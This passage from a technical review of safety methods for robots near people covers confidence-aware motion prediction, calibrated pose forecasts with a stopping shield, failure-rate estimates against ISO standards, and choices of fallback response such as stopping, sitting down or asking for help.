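Sixteen walks per setting is a small sample, and because the walks were recorded, the people could not react to the robot by stepping aside or flinching. Fisac and colleagues also flew a real quadcopter around a person, as a demonstration without measured results.

### Planning for every likely movement

A robot could avoid the dilution problem by keeping clear of everywhere the person could reach, known as the forward reachable set. However, the quadcopter's flying area was 3.66 m square, and someone standing in the middle could reach any corner within 2.6 seconds, so the robot would soon have nowhere to fly.

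*Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020; published online June 2019) is the journal version of the 2018 method and connects the two approaches. In a workshop talk with the same title, Bajcsy (2019) presented confidence as a way to decide which part of the reachable set the robot must avoid. That part is small when the model fits and grows as the fit gets worse.

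In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) used this to make a different kind of forecast. Their method drops every action whose probability is below a threshold δ, treats the rest as equally possible, and computes every position that some sequence of them could lead to. In the eight-direction example with δ at 5%, only the straight step remains if β is certain to be 10. After the deviation that cuts the probability of β = 10 to 0.16, every direction has at least a 10% chance, so the robot must allow for all eight.

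The calculation also tracks how the robot's beliefs would change along each route, because a person who has turned left once is more likely to turn left again. The guarantee holds only if every action that is likely enough under the person's real behaviour is also likely enough under the robot's current beliefs. The robot does not need the exact probabilities, which helps when its starting assumptions are poor. If δ is too high, the method discards real possibilities.

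Bansal and colleagues simulated a case in which the model contained two goals and the person walked straight between them to a third. A standard Bayesian forecast gave too little probability to the space directly ahead of the person, and the robot collided with them. The new forecast covered that space, and the robot stayed out of it. A test with a wheeled robot and a real participant gave consistent results. Because the Bayesian forecast in this comparison inferred only the goal and could not lower its confidence in the model as a whole, the collision does not show that Fisac and colleagues' method would have failed.

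The same mathematics can show how long a robot needs to regain confidence. In one example, the robot started with a 10% belief that a person was walking predictably and a 90% belief that they were moving at random. Reaching 90% belief in predictable walking took 3.2 seconds if the person walked straight and 11.2 seconds if they kept veering by 15 degrees, the least informative movement that still counted as predictable. A robot that has wrongly lost confidence may therefore spend many seconds keeping clear of someone who is walking predictably.

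### Neural forecasts, faster updates and adaptive margins

Nakamura and Bansal applied model confidence to Trajectron++, a neural network that forecasts how human drivers will steer and accelerate. Trajectron++ has no β, so they divided the variance of its forecasts by a confidence value between 0.03 and 1. The lowest value makes the standard deviation 5.8 times as large as in the original forecast. Recomputing the reachable set whenever confidence changes would be too slow, so they trained another network in advance to output the set for any combination of speed and control limits.

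They tried the system on two recorded traffic scenes in which a driver did something Trajectron++ failed to predict. In both, the automated car approached at 21 metres per second.

| Scene | Danger detected with confidence | Danger detected without it |
|---|---|---|
| Driver makes a U-turn from the far lane | 47 m before the stop line | 5.3 m before |
| Driver passes a stop sign too early | 37.3 m before the stop line | 5.8 m before |

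The car stopped in time with confidence estimation and crashed in both scenes without it. These are two chosen examples, so they can't establish how often the method would help or brake unnecessarily. The reachable set is also not a worst-case bound, despite the phrase "safety assurances". Nakamura and Bansal allowed only for steering and acceleration in the central 7% of each predicted distribution, which they chose to match the size of sets in earlier work. Even so, a driver who held an extreme value of that range for three seconds might cover more ground than most real drivers would.

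Slow computation limited the early systems. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) replaced the full calculation with 8,192 simulated walkers, each with its own sampled goal and β, run in parallel on a graphics card. A ten-step forecast for one person took 0.008 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for a simple version on an ordinary processor. The wheeled robot moved among several people at up to 1.1 metres per second. With five people in the room, it updated all the forecasts 11 times a second.

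The experiments also exposed problems that faster computing does not solve. With several people present, the forecasts filled most of the free space and the robot became too cautious. Lu and colleagues responded by ruling out fast movements for anyone whom the camera detected as standing still. This frees space, but the forecasts no longer allow for someone standing at a counter who suddenly hurries off. They report near-misses, but not how many, and attribute them to tracking errors and a mismatch between the model and real behaviour. Their planner heavily penalised positions with a collision probability of 10% or more, a much looser limit than the 1% used in 2018.

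Another approach leaves the forecast alone and changes the distance that the robot keeps. Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, measured how far a human model's errors had distorted the robot's safety calculations in simulated encounters. They used a relative of conformal prediction to turn these errors into safety margins, then trained a small network to choose a margin for the current situation. In simulated crowds, with 500 runs per method, the results were:

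| Safety margin | Collisions | Goal reached | Safety constraint violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for uncertainty | 38.8% | 96.4% | 81.4% |
| Fixed | 10.2% | 31.6% | 49.0% |
| Adjusted to the situation | 3.0% | 84.8% | 53.2% |

Adjusting the margin was safer and more useful than keeping it constant, although the robot still often violated its safety constraint. A model trained on recordings without robots generated the pedestrians, so the results don't show how the margins would work with people who respond to a robot. *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a similar adjustment for a robot working near a person's hands, where the margin depends on how uncertain the forecast of the hands' movement is.

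### People who react to the robot

Fisac and colleagues assume that the person ignores the robot. They argue that this is realistic for small drones that keep out of people's way, and that a person who steps aside only makes a collision less likely. But Lu and colleagues found that people often adjusted their movements to the robot, which made them harder to predict.

The assumption can also make the robot more cautious than necessary. If someone slows down to let the robot pass, a model that leaves the robot out won't predict this, so confidence in the model falls even though the person is cooperating.

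Tian, Sun and colleagues tested this with simulated cars in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (2021). Their model treats the human driver as either a follower, who makes room for the robot car, or a leader, who expects the robot car to make room. The robot infers the driver's role and β together and uses them to narrow the range of driver actions it must guard against. A safety controller takes over when a collision could otherwise become unavoidable. If neither role fits the driver's behavior, β falls and the robot guards against everything the driver could physically do.

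In a roundabout, a safety controller that always guarded against the worst case was active 23.3% of the time when the driver behaved as modelled. A controller that inferred the driver's role and how confident to be in the model was active 4.7% of the time. With a distracted driver who ignored the robot car, the figures were 42.1% and 41.7%, so the second controller became almost as cautious as the first. Neither controller had a collision in 20 interactions with each type of driver.

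When β was removed, the robot relied fully on its model of the distracted driver, and 25% of interactions ended in a collision. When β was kept but the model ignored the robot's influence on the driver, confidence stayed low even with a cooperative driver, and the safety controller was active 24.7% of the time. In this test, assuming that people do not react to the robot reduced efficiency but not safety.

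A model of human movement that ignores the robot may be less safe at a kitchen table than on the road. A driver who reacts to another car usually tries to avoid it, but a person who is offered a cup reaches towards the robot's gripper, which the model would not predict.

### Doubt comes only after a deviation

Confidence in the model falls only after the person has done something unexpected. If the first unexpected movement is the one that causes the collision, the update comes too late. A hand moving at 1 metre per second reaches a gripper 20 cm away in a fifth of a second. Faster updates shorten the delay but cannot remove it, because the robot still has to detect part of the movement and then stop.

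Designers can reduce the danger by never letting the robot become fully confident. Fading does this to some extent. In the eight-direction example, it keeps at least 5% of the probability on β = 0.05 before each observation, which gives a direct step to the left at least a 0.6% chance. But a planner with a 1% limit would still accept that risk. A worst-case forecast with a low δ covers more unexpected movements but requires more space and time. For movements that nobody can foresee, the robot has to be slow enough, or far enough away, to stop in time no matter what the person does.

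High confidence also needs checking, because β only compares the candidates the designers chose. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends testing confidence estimates against observed accuracy. For a walking model, developers could collect all the steps the robot rated about 1% likely and check whether people took roughly one in a hundred of them. Fisac and colleagues report distances and flight times but no such check.

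A person can also do something dangerous while moving as the model predicts. Fisac and colleagues' model contains only a person's position on the floor, and the forbidden square extends 15 cm in each direction from its centre, before the allowance for tracking error. If someone walks straight to the kettle while stretching out an arm, the robot's confidence rises with every step, although the arm reaches well beyond the square. To account for the arm, the robot needs to forecast the whole body's movement, usually with a neural network.

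## Guarding a learned predictor of body movement

A neural network can forecast where a person's head, elbows and wrists will be, but its forecasts may fail when the person or the movement is unlike those in its training data. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that puts an error margin around each forecast, checks whether the network's inputs are familiar, and uses a separate component to stop the robot in time. The paper also estimates how often the robot would still hit someone, which none of the policy monitors described so far does.

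### From camera images to spheres

The pipeline turns images into a forecast in four steps:

1. A network called YOLO26 finds 13 of the person's joints in the images from two cameras, and estimates how far off each position might be.
2. Triangulation combines the two views into a point in space for each joint. The error estimates carry over, so a wrist that is hard to see gets a larger uncertainty.
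3. A second network takes the last 50 poses, which cover two seconds, and predicts the next ten, which cover 0.4 seconds. For each joint it outputs a position p̂ and a covariance matrix C, which describes the likely error in every direction.
4. Conformal calibration turns each predicted position into a sphere that should contain the real joint 99.99% of the time.

The fourth step compares the actual error with the error that the network expected:

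score = ‖p − p̂‖ / √λ_max(C)

Here p is the joint's true position and λ_max(C) is the largest variance in any direction. If a wrist is 6 cm from its predicted position and the network predicted a standard deviation of 2 cm, the score is 3. Thumm and colleagues set α to the 99.99th percentile of the scores from held-out recordings. The sphere's radius is α√λ_max(C). If α is 6, a joint with a predicted standard deviation of 2 cm gets a radius of 12 cm, and one with 5 cm gets 30 cm.

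Each of the 13 joints has its own α for each of the ten future moments, so a forecast consists of 130 spheres. Even if every sphere misses only 0.01% of the time, up to 1.3% of forecasts could contain at least one miss. On test recordings from Human3.6M, a public collection of human movement, 0.016% of joint positions fell outside their spheres, somewhat above the target.

### The safety shield

The pipeline uses SARA shield to check that the robot can stop before it reaches the person. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes the shield.

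Every 4 milliseconds, the shield adds a braking movement to the next small step of the intended movement, so that the sequence ends in a complete stop. It compares the space the robot would sweep with the space the person could occupy until that stop. To calculate the person's space, it joins the spheres of neighbouring joints into capsules and adds the thickness of the body part. Between predicted moments, which are 40 milliseconds apart, it increases the radius at 2 metres per second, or by up to 8 cm.

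If the two spaces do not overlap, the robot takes the step. Otherwise, it carries out the braking movement that the shield approved in the previous cycle. Because the robot starts from a standstill, it always has an approved way to stop, whatever the policy proposes.

This argument holds only if the person stays within the calculated space. The 2024 version assumed a maximum body speed of 1.6 metres per second and a known maximum measurement error, which the researchers obtained with a motion-tracking system. A network that finds joints in camera images has no known maximum error, so the 2026 pipeline uses the calibrated spheres instead of an assumed maximum error.

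The 2024 shield also allowed gentle contact. It limited the robot's kinetic energy according to the body part at risk, with stricter limits where the robot could clamp someone against a table or between its own links. The 2026 experiments used a simpler rule that forbade any overlap until the robot had stopped. Under that rule, the kitchen arm could hold out the cup and wait for the person to take it, but could not move the cup into their hand.

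### Checking the image and the movement

The spheres are reliable only for inputs like those in the calibration data, so the pipeline has two OOD checks. One scores the image from the first camera, and the other scores the history of 50 poses. Images from the second camera have no check of their own. A smeared lens on the first camera might trigger the image check, while someone crawling under the table might trigger the pose check even if the image is sharp.

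Both checks use a method from *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (Miani, Beretta and Hauberg, 2024) that measures how much the network's output depends on weights that the training data left undetermined. Suppose a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ was 0 in every training example. Training determined w₁, but any value of w₂ would have fitted the data equally well. For the new input (3, 0), w₂ has no effect on the output, so the score is 0. For (1, 3), the output changes by three times any change in w₂, so the score is 3² = 9.

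The general formula is

score(x) = ‖J(x)‖² − ‖J(x)U‖²

where J(x) contains the effect of each weight on the output, and the columns of U are the directions in which the training data determined the weights. The method works on a finished network without retraining it. U would take up too much memory for a large network, so Miani and colleagues store a compressed version, at the cost of a small error.

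The computing time grows with the number of outputs, so Thumm and colleagues compress each network's outputs into eight numbers before scoring them. This makes the checks less accurate. They set the thresholds so that the checks reject about 10% of familiar inputs.

### Reusing an earlier forecast

Discarding every forecast based on a rejected pose would be too strict, because each pose stays in the history for 50 steps, so one rejected image would block new forecasts for two seconds. If the image check rejected 5% of images independently, 92.3% of time steps (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) would have no valid forecast, and a kitchen arm following this rule would hardly ever move.

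The pipeline replaces a rejected pose with the one it had predicted for that moment. It accepts a new forecast only if the movement check passes and the last three poses all came from accepted images. Otherwise it keeps using the old forecast, moved forward by one step. The old forecast covers only 0.4 seconds, so the robot cannot rely on it during a long run of rejected images.

Thumm and colleagues tested this rule on the Human3.6M recordings. Compared with the strict rule of requiring 50 accepted images in a row, it reduced the share of time steps with too few recent real poses from 16.6% to 12.6%. The paper's introduction describes this 24% reduction as a result in real-world operation. The average position error rose by only 1.9%. The strict rule did much better on these recordings than the 92.3% calculation suggests, probably because rejected images tended to come in groups.

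The 99.99% guarantee does not cover reused forecasts, because the calibration used only fresh ones. Exchangeability also becomes doubtful, since the pipeline reuses a forecast just when something unusual has happened. If a person who is sitting still dives for a falling spoon and the image check rejects the blurred image, the shield continues with a forecast made before the dive. Thumm and colleagues argue that an earlier forecast is more likely to resemble the calibration data than one based on a rejected input. That is a reasonable argument for reusing the forecast, but it does not establish how large the spheres should then be.

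Reuse is also common. The pipeline accepted a fresh forecast in only 74.7% of time steps, up from 68.7% under the strict rule.

### Dangerous failures per hour

Engineers rate the safety functions of machines by how often they fail dangerously. For this pipeline, a dangerous failure is a contact between the robot and the person during a movement that the shield had approved as safe. The standard ISO 13849-1 sorts average failure rates into five performance levels, which Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* also lists:

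| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Operating hours per failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 333,000 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 333,000 to 1 million |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million |

Robots that work alongside people commonly need level d. Nobody can run a robot for millions of hours to check that it meets this level, so Thumm and colleagues estimate the rate from three numbers.

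The shield makes a check every 0.004 seconds, or 900,000 per hour. The probability that at least one joint lies outside its sphere is at most 0.013. This figure includes a statistical allowance for the limited test data, in which neighbouring forecasts are nearly identical. To estimate the probability that such a miss leads to a contact, the researchers simulated 2.65 × 10¹¹ cases, placing the person's recorded movement at random positions and angles around a robot that was moving objects. Four cases ended in a dangerous contact.

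Four events could be a lucky result. At the confidence level the researchers chose, the calculation has to allow for an expected number of about 21.5, because even then four or fewer would occur about five times in a million. The bound is therefore

900,000 × 0.013 × 21.5 / (2.65 × 10¹¹) ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

This equals about one dangerous failure in 120 years of continuous operation, just inside level d, with a stated confidence of 99.999%. Without the allowance, the four events would give 1.8 × 10⁻⁷.

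### Comparison with a constant speed

The usual alternative to a learned forecast is to assume that the person could move in any direction at a fixed speed. ISO 13855, the standard for placing protective devices around machines, gives a speed of 2 metres per second. At that speed, a wrist could be anywhere within 80 cm of where it started after 0.4 seconds. The network's average error at 0.4 seconds was 6.9 cm when it received accurate poses, so its spheres can be much smaller.

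The researchers compared four ways to calculate the space around the person:

| Method | Median volume (m³) | Volume exceeded in 5% of cases (m³) | Dangerous contacts | Bound per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 0.686 | 3.244 | 0 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Separate α for each joint and moment | 0.090 | 0.651 | 4 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| One α for the whole forecast | 0.413 | 6.352 | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
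| Network's own error estimates, uncalibrated | 0.011 | 0.174 | 24,722 | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

The constant-speed method's median volume is 7.6 times that of the main version, but its bound is about one-sixth as high. The main version therefore gives the robot more room to work, with a higher estimated risk that is still below the limit for level d.

Using one α for the whole forecast deserves more attention than the paper gives it. This version calibrates on the worst of the 130 scores in each forecast, so its guarantee covers all the spheres at once. Its median volume and its bound are both smaller than the constant-speed method's. But its largest volumes are about twice as big, so the robot would sometimes have to stop for someone far away.

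Calibration is essential. If the shield used the network's error estimates without calibrating them, the bound would be about one dangerous contact every 62 hours (last row).

### What the bound leaves out

The 2.65 × 10¹¹ cases come from only 436 failed forecasts, each placed around the robot about 600 million times. This measures the effect of where the person stands very precisely, but it gives little evidence about whether other people would produce worse failures. All the test recordings show one person, and the calibration recordings show one other. The 99.999% confidence therefore does not extend to a new user with different habits.

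The bound also depends on how long people spend in the robot's path. In the simulation, the person was always within 10 metres of the robot but in its path for only 2.3 minutes per hour. Someone sitting beside a kitchen arm could be in its path for the whole hour. If the risk grew in proportion, the bound would rise 26-fold to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is level a.

Thumm and colleagues removed all movements faster than 2 metres per second from the test data, because the constant-speed method does not allow for them. People can move their hands faster than that, and *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions* reports hand speeds of up to 7.4 metres per second, although some of the highest values may be tracking errors. The failure calculation also appears to leave out the moments when the pipeline reuses an old forecast.

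The OOD checks contributed almost nothing to the result. In these recordings, they filtered out only 2 of the 436 failed forecasts, and the rest came from inputs the checks accepted as familiar. If the checks rejected about 10% of the test inputs, as intended, rejecting the same number at random would have removed about 44 failed forecasts.

The checks did much better on inputs that were obviously wrong. The image check had an AUC of 0.998 for distinguishing the human recordings from pictures of tigers, and the movement check had an AUC of 0.986 for detecting poses in shuffled order. Neither test resembles the harder cases in a home, such as a person half hidden by a fridge door.

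In *SPARC*, Hossain, Teusch and Müller (2026) report a score that was more closely related to forecasting errors, using another network on Human3.6M. The score measures how unusual the features in the network's last layer are, and needs no extra runs. The 10% of movements with the highest scores had 1.79 times the average error. They caution that the score depends on what the network has learned and is not a universal OOD detector. They measured average errors, not the rare large ones that matter most here.

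The pipeline is also slow. It takes 66 milliseconds per image on a fast graphics card, including 45 for the two OOD checks. A new image arrives every 40 milliseconds, so a program that finishes one image before starting the next has to skip some. In 66 milliseconds, a hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 13 cm. Thumm and colleagues leave real-time guarantees to future work. They also tried the pipeline on a real Franka arm with a single depth camera. They report that the robot always stopped before the operator could reach it, but they don't report how many times they tested this.

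### Why a low failure rate is not enough for level d

A failure rate below 10⁻⁶ is necessary for level d but not sufficient, because the standard also sets requirements for the hardware and for how developers avoid design errors. Thumm and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline has only one channel, meaning one chain of sensors and computing with no backup. It cannot on its own meet the requirements of a fault-tolerant design, in which the safety function must survive any single fault.

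The usual calculation covers systems that break. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026) gives formulas for the failure rates of control systems with one or two channels, with and without self-diagnosis. The pipeline's bound covers wrong forecasts from a system that is working normally, so a complete estimate would need both. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes adding the failure rates of a safety function's parts as the preferred method. If wrong forecasts count as one part, they account for 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ of the permitted 10⁻⁶, leaving only 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ for the cameras, computer and brakes together.

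The guide also notes that the standard's software section has no requirements specific to artificial intelligence. ISO 13849-1 therefore gives developers no agreed procedure for showing that a learned forecast is good enough.

### Adjusting the distance to the hand

*Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions* describes a controller that changes the robot's path instead of switching between moving and braking. A control barrier function limits the robot's velocity as it approaches a boundary. The controller then chooses the command closest to the intended one that respects this limit. A network predicts the position of the person's palm over the next second, and the required distance is

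d_min + min(γσ, d_min)

where σ measures the forecast's uncertainty along the line between robot and hand, and γ sets how much this uncertainty counts. If d_min is 10 cm, the robot keeps between 10 and 20 cm away, however uncertain the forecast becomes.

In one test, the robot swept back and forth above a wooden hand that a second robot raised at up to 1 metre per second. The controller crossed the safety boundary by more than 1 cm an average of 0.2 times per run, compared with 7 times without the uncertainty term and 43 times for a standard controller that responded only to the hand's current position.

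A human operator then made similar movements with one hand while the robot delivered an object to the other. The new controller averaged 2 violations, compared with 34.3 for a controller that used forecasts without their uncertainty and 94.3 for the standard one. It also finished slightly sooner than both. But the trial had only one operator and three runs, and the reported spread suggests that the new controller had no violations in two runs and six in the third.

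The design allows these violations so that the controller can always find a command. Breaking a distance limit incurs a penalty, and the penalty for predicted positions is smaller when the forecast is uncertain. The error estimates were also too narrow at the extremes, since the 99% intervals contained the hand only 97.6% of the time. The method is useful for smooth cooperation, but it has no equivalent of the shield's approved stop. It also tracks only the hand, so it would not keep the robot away from a person's face.

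### People and situations outside the data

Human3.6M shows adult actors, and the standards behind these methods are also limited. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of ISO 13855, covers people aged 14 and older and excludes running, jumping and falling. ISO (2010), the edition that Thumm and colleagues used for comparison, also excludes those movements. These sources therefore provide no evidence that either the constant speed or the learned forecast would hold for a toddler who runs to the table and trips.

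*WheelPose* (2024) reports that existing programs for finding joints in images perform poorly on wheelchair users, because the training data contain too few of them. Suitable data can help. *WheelPoser* describes a system that uses four motion sensors on the body and wheelchair and was trained on 167 minutes of recordings of wheelchair users. Its average joint error is 6.7 cm, less than a third of that of similar systems. The comparison involves motion sensors, not cameras, but it suggests how large the errors can be when a system has learned from other bodies. It is unknown whether the pipeline's OOD checks would reject a wheelchair user.

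The calculation leaves out objects that people carry. The capsules surround only body parts, so the shield would treat the space occupied by a pan handle or a knife as empty. Developers could enlarge the capsule around the hand, but they would have to choose a length in advance or add a program that recognises the object. A large tray could also hide the joints behind it. The pose network might then output a larger uncertainty, but these experiments did not test the network with carried objects.

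The pipeline also assumes that exactly one person is present throughout. It treats an empty image as out of distribution and has no procedure for people entering or leaving. The 2024 shield can handle several people, and it groups body parts from different people if the robot might clamp them together. But it can protect only people whose positions it receives. If a child walks up while the pipeline is following a parent, the shield may approve a movement through the space where the child is standing.

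## Choosing what the robot does after an alarm

An alarm helps a person only if the robot then does something safer than it had planned. Stopping, backing away and switching off can each injure someone, so the response has to fit the situation. The robot also has to respond in time, and the policy monitor, the monitor of the human movement model and the safety shield work at very different speeds.

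### How the three components fit together

A simple program receives alarms from the policy monitor and from the human-movement monitor, which tracks how reliable the robot's forecast of the person's movement is. The program chooses between the policy's plan and a fallback, and the safety shield checks the chosen movement.

| Policy monitor | Human-movement monitor | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
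| No alarm | No alarm | Continue the task with the shield active | Either monitor may have missed something |
| Alarm | No alarm | Stop following the policy, then set down the load, ask a question or call an operator | The policy may be wrong, but the forecast is still good enough to plan a careful fallback |
| No alarm | Alarm | Slow down and keep further away, or pause if there is too little room | The policy may still manage the task, but the person could move anywhere |
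| Alarm | Alarm | Make a controlled stop, release any pressure on the person and call for help | A longer movement would depend on a forecast that the robot cannot trust |

The fallback should not come from the policy that caused the alarm. The shield and the program that chooses the fallback should keep working even if the policy's computer fails. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes a similar separation in the company's humanoid, Digit, which has a dedicated onboard safety computer that can intervene if the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision.

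### A time budget

Suppose someone suddenly walks towards the arm and the human movement model did not predict it. The monitor needs 0.5 seconds of movement as evidence, computation takes 0.1 seconds, and the arm takes 0.4 seconds to brake. At 2 metres per second, the person covers 2 metres in the one second before the arm stops.

The arm's own movement adds to this distance. If it approaches the person at 0.5 metres per second, it travels 30 cm before it starts to brake and another 10 cm while braking, so the gap must be at least 2.4 metres at the start. If the arm moves at half that speed and brakes equally hard, the gap must still be about 1.8 metres, because most of the distance comes from the person's movement.

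A shield is faster because it does not wait for evidence that the person is behaving unusually. In the camera-based pipeline that Thumm and colleagues tested, the latest image may be 40 milliseconds old, and processing takes another 66. The shield's 4-millisecond cycle and 0.4 seconds of braking bring the total to about half a second, in which a person could walk 1 metre. The pipeline forecasts only 0.4 seconds ahead, so an arm that relied on its forecasts would have to brake faster than in this example.

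A policy monitor can take much longer to raise an alarm. FIPER's alarms came on average 30% of the way through the longest rollout, or 9 seconds into a 30-second task. A person could walk 18 metres in 9 seconds. The delay after a fault appears may be shorter, since the 9 seconds are counted from the start of the task, but the monitor offers no protection before its alarm.

| Component | Time until the arm stops | Distance walked at 2 m/s | Protection that can rest on it |
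|---|---|---|---|
| Safety shield | About 0.5 s | About 1 m | Stopping the arm before it hits someone |
| Human-movement monitor | 1 s | 2 m | Slowing the arm and widening its margins before the person is close |
| Policy monitor | 9.4 s | About 19 m | Preventing failed tasks and harm that develops slowly |

Protection against a moving arm therefore has to come from the shield. But a shield that checks only distances may allow the robot to pour tea into someone's lap or hand a child a knife. A policy monitor might detect these mistakes, though perhaps too late, so designers also need to limit the harm they can do, for example by using a cup with a lid and keeping knives out of the robot's reach.

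### When a fallback injures someone

The same fallback can be safe in one position and dangerous in another:

| Fallback | When it is safe | How it can injure |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Nobody is touching the arm and there is room to stop | A slow arm can still clamp a hand, and a walking robot may need a quick step to stay upright |
| Hold still | The robot is stable and not pressing on anyone | It keeps a trapped hand trapped, or a hot load above someone |
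| Yield softly to contact | The load is light or securely supported | The arm may sink, spill its load or fall onto someone |
| Retreat | The path is clear, including the space around the elbow | The arm may hit someone behind it or drag a caught sleeve |
| Set down the load | A clear, stable surface is within reach | The load may land on a hand or tip off the edge |
| Hand over to an operator | The robot can wait safely until the operator understands the scene | The operator may respond late or move the arm into someone out of view |
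| Ask a question | The instruction is unclear and waiting is safe | A wrong answer may start a dangerous movement, or the person may lean into the arm's path to reply |

Holding still is particularly dangerous if the arm is already clamping a hand. In the earlier example, freezing the target 15 cm beyond the hand would keep the force at 150 newtons. Moving the target to the arm's current position removes that push, although locked joints could still prevent the person from pulling the hand out.

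Making the arm softer reduces the force on the hand but makes the arm worse at carrying things. If the controller pushes with 1 newton per centimetre instead of 10, the force on the hand falls to 15 newtons. But if the robot has also failed to allow for the weight of a half-kilogram cup of tea, about 5 newtons, the soft arm sinks by 5 cm instead of the stiff arm's half a centimetre. One compromise is to soften the arm only in the direction of the contact and keep it stiff vertically, provided the hand is not underneath.

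Retracing the arm's last path is usually safer than taking a new route, because the arm just passed through that space without hitting anything. The person may have moved into it since, so the shield still has to check the movement. Moving away is the wrong response if the robot has caught somebody, as happened when Cruise's taxi tried to pull over with a woman underneath.

### Keeping a way out while a slower model thinks

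Some alarms need more interpretation than a fast monitor can provide. A large vision-language model might recognise that an unfamiliar object on the table is only a new tablecloth clip, but the model that Agia and colleagues used in Sentinel took 14 seconds on average to respond. A planner can let the robot keep working while it waits for the answer, as long as every movement leaves it a way to reach a safe state.

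Suppose the kitchen arm is carrying tea across the table when the fast monitor raises an alarm. The planner finds a clear spot where the arm could set down the cup within three seconds. It then allows only movements that leave the arm able to reach that spot, or another like it, in time. The arm can continue to the edge of the table but not out over the person's lap. The arm completes the handover if the slower model finds nothing wrong, and otherwise sets down the cup.

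Like the shield, this always keeps an approved fallback ready, but the fallback is longer and more useful than a stop. It has a similar weakness, because the person may put a hand on the clear spot during those 14 seconds. The planner therefore has to keep checking the spot, and the arm needs a faster fallback in case all such spots become blocked.

### Stopping a humanoid without letting it fall

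A robot arm bolted to a table usually stays upright when it loses power, but a humanoid has to keep adjusting its legs and body to balance. The external safety controller on an earlier version of Agility Robotics' Digit created a new danger, because the robot fell when communication with the controller failed.

Agility Robotics gave its humanoid robot Digit a category 1 stop, which brings a machine to a controlled halt before cutting the power. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the emergency stop keeps the motors powered until Digit can stop without falling over. Agility still kept these robots behind physical barriers because it did not consider the controlled stop enough to protect people nearby.

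In September 2026, Agility presented Digit 5, a robot it designed to work near people without barriers. The company's press release, quoted in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026), lists the robot's responses to people as "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the promotional video, in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Digit 5 also gives visual and audible signals before it moves.

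Lowering the body reduces the energy of a possible fall, so sitting down can be better than freezing upright. *Андроид Agility Robotics присел при опасном сближении с людьми* (Фокин, 2026) gives the weight of Agility Robotics' android as 129 kg. Assuming its centre of mass is 90 cm above the floor when it stands and 40 cm when it sits, a fall can release about 1,140 joules from standing and about 510 joules from sitting. But sitting down takes time and space, and the robot may injure someone by sitting on their foot.

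Once the robot is stable, it can switch off some motors. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive says that a robot approaching someone in an aisle should recognise that they are human and then power off parts of itself. A standing humanoid could power off its arms and keep its legs powered.

Digit 5 responds to people nearby, not to signs that its policy is failing, so it can protect a person only if it detects them. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours of operation. It also reports that earlier models had to work behind barriers, so those hours are little evidence of how safely a robot can share a floor with people. The first customers should receive Digit 5 in the first half of 2027.

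### When to ask a question

If a person says "pass me the cup" and there are two cups on the table, the robot can ask which one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for deciding when such a question is necessary. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence score.

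KnowNo uses conformal prediction to set the minimum score an option needs to stay on the list. Suppose the minimum is 0.2. If the blue cup scores 0.55 and the red cup 0.30, both stay and the robot asks. If the blue cup scores 0.85 and nothing else reaches 0.2, the robot picks up the blue cup. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo is calibrated on the lowest score any correct step received, so that the guarantee covers the whole task.

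They tested the method on a real arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen:

| Task and method | Correct plan | Completed task | Help requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | In 58% of steps and 92% of trials |
| Sorting food, no help | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Office kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | In 67% of trials |
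| Office kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | Never |

Asking for help doubled the success rate in the sorting task, but the robot needed help in almost every trial. In the kitchen, the robot met its target for correct plans but failed to carry out about one correct plan in eight. The robot can ask which cup the person wants, but the answer cannot improve its grip. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out its plans and that the person answers correctly.

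*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses the first of these assumptions. The system samples several action plans from the policy, predicts their outcomes with a world model and describes each outcome in words. A vision-language model compares the descriptions with the instruction, and can choose "none of the above". After calibration, the robot acts if exactly one outcome remains and asks a question if several do. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks a person to correct its movements, and later learns from the correction. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement over uncalibrated methods when instructions are ambiguous.

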